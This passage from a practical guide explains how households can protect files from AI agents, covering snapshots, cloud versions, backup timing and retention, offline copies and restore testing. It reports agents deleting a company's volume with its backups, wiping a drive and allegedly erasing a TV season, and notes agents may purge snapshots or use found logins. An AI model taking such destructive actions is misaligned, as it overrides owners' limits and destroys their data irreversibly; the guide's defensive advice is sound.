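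Git normally stores its history inside the project folder, so a deletion there can erase the history too, as in the options-data accident. A copy on a server such as GitHub survives this kind of deletion, although an agent with the owner's login may be able to overwrite it.

### Disk snapshots

A disk snapshot records the state of every file on a disk or a section of it, so it can undo later changes made by any program. Snapshots are available through Btrfs and ZFS on Linux, APFS on the Mac and shadow copies on Windows. A new snapshot takes up almost no space because the system keeps extra data only for files that have since changed. But many computers don't take regular snapshots until somebody sets them up.

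If an agent deletes 40 gigabytes of videos that a snapshot still holds, it frees almost no space and may go on to delete the snapshots as well. Deleting snapshots on Linux and Windows normally requires administrator rights, which is a good reason not to give those rights to a clean-up agent.

Rolling back to a snapshot erases everything the owner has done since it was taken. Zhong and colleagues point out that in ZFS it also discards the evidence of what went wrong. Copying only the missing files out of the snapshot avoids both losses.

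A snapshot normally shares a disk with the files it protects, so it can't help if the disk fails or somebody erases it.

### Cloud file versions

A command run on the computer usually can't remove deleted files that a cloud service keeps, such as the Davidovs' photographs. But an agent that controls a browser signed in to the service often can, because the website may have a button to delete them permanently.

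The owner should check how long the service keeps deleted files and whether it also keeps old versions of changed ones. Without old versions, the service can't reverse a silent overwrite.

### How often to back up

If an owner makes a backup every T hours and an accident is equally likely at any moment, the loss ranges from nothing to T hours of changes. The average is

T / 2

With nightly backups, that is 12 hours of changes on average and 24 at worst. Hourly backups reduce the average to 30 minutes.

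The owner chooses when an unattended run starts, so they can schedule a backup to finish just before it. If the backup finishes at 01:55 and the agent starts work at 02:00, an accident can lose at most five minutes of the owner's changes, plus any made during the run. If the backup runs at 03:00, the latest good copy is 23 hours old when the agent starts, and the next backup records any damage.

### How long to keep the copies

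The owner also has to notice the damage before the last good copy expires. Suppose a computer makes a backup every night at 01:00 and keeps the latest 14. On day 0, an hour after the backup, an agent overwrites a budget spreadsheet with a blank one. If the owner first opens it on day 20, all 14 backups contain the blank version.

The backup program made the last good copy at 01:00 on day 0 and deleted it on day 14 to make room for a new one. The owner tries to recover the spreadsheet on day 20, six days too late. The backups have run without error every night, but the oldest remaining copy is from day 7, and all 14 copies contain the blank spreadsheet.

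Let K be how long the program keeps each copy and D the delay before anyone notices the damage. The last good copy may already be up to T old when the accident happens, so recovery is certain only if

K > D + T

Keeping every nightly copy for a year satisfies this for most household losses but may take a lot of space. Many backup programs can thin out older copies instead:

| Copies kept | Result on day 20 |
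|---|---|
| 14 nightly | No good copy |
| 30 nightly | The version from an hour before the accident |
| 14 nightly and 8 weekly | A version up to a week older than the accident |

The third schedule reaches back eight weeks with only 22 copies. However, if the owner creates a file on a Tuesday and the agent destroys it that Thursday, the weekly copies may miss it. A few yearly copies are worth the space for folders that people open once a year, such as tax records.

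### Where the backup lives

In April 2026 an agent deleted a storage volume belonging to PocketOS, a software company. The backups were in the same volume, so the deletion removed them too.

That autumn, the Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige* lost the fully edited episodes of its second season, which was due to start on 22 November. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) reports that unnamed sources cited by the newspaper Aftonbladet blamed an AI agent. The sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server.

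The broadcaster, TV4, denies that an agent was responsible for the loss of its reality series (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*) and blames human error and a failed backup (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*). The show needs a complete re-edit and has moved to 2027. The cause remains disputed, but on either account the editors had no usable copy.

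By contrast, after an agent wiped one user's C: drive, the user reportedly restored it from a backup on the network. Storing a backup on the network isn't enough to protect it, though. If the network drive had appeared on the computer as a folder that the user's account could change, the same kind of command could have emptied it.

Extra copies help only if they don't fail together. Suppose each of two backups has a 5% chance of being unusable when the owner needs it. If the failures are independent, the chance that both are unusable is 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. If both are on a volume that one command can delete, the second adds no protection against that command.

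A household can keep a backup out of an agent's reach in several ways:

- **An external drive that the owner unplugs after each backup.** It is cheap and effective, but people forget to plug it in.
- **A second computer that collects the files.** It has permission to read the first computer, and the first has no permission to change anything on it.
- **An online backup service that refuses early deletions.** The owner should keep the password for changing this setting off the computer, because an agent can use any login it finds there.

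A folder that simply mirrors another is not a substitute for these, since the next update repeats the agent's deletions in the copy.

### The first minutes after a loss

What the owner does next can turn a recoverable loss into a permanent one:

1. **Stop the agent and every program it has started.** Don't let the agent attempt a repair.
2. **Protect the remaining copies.** Unplug the backup drive and pause synchronisation and scheduled backups, so that they don't copy the damage or delete the last good version.
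3. **Stop writing to the disk.** Close other programs, and don't download recovery software onto the same disk.
4. **Copy the logs and the harness's transcripts to another disk.** They may show exactly which files to look for.
5. **Look for copies, starting with the nearest.** Restore them to a new folder on another disk, so that an old version doesn't replace something newer.

If no copy turns up, the owner should shut down the computer to keep background programs from overwriting more of the lost data, and consider hiring a recovery specialist.

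### Testing a restore

A backup program can report success every night while saving the wrong folder, or saving files that nobody can open because the owner has lost the password. The owner should check by restoring a few files from both the newest and the oldest backup to an empty folder, opening them, and comparing them with any originals that haven't changed since the backup.

Restoring a few files is enough to reveal a backup that has failed completely. For a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects one file in 100, the owner needs to restore about 300 randomly chosen files, which a script can compare by hash. The test should also include one large folder, so the owner can estimate whether a full restore would take an hour or a week.

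Before leaving an agent to work alone, the owner should have at least one copy of their files that the agent can't alter with its credentials, and should have successfully restored files from that copy.
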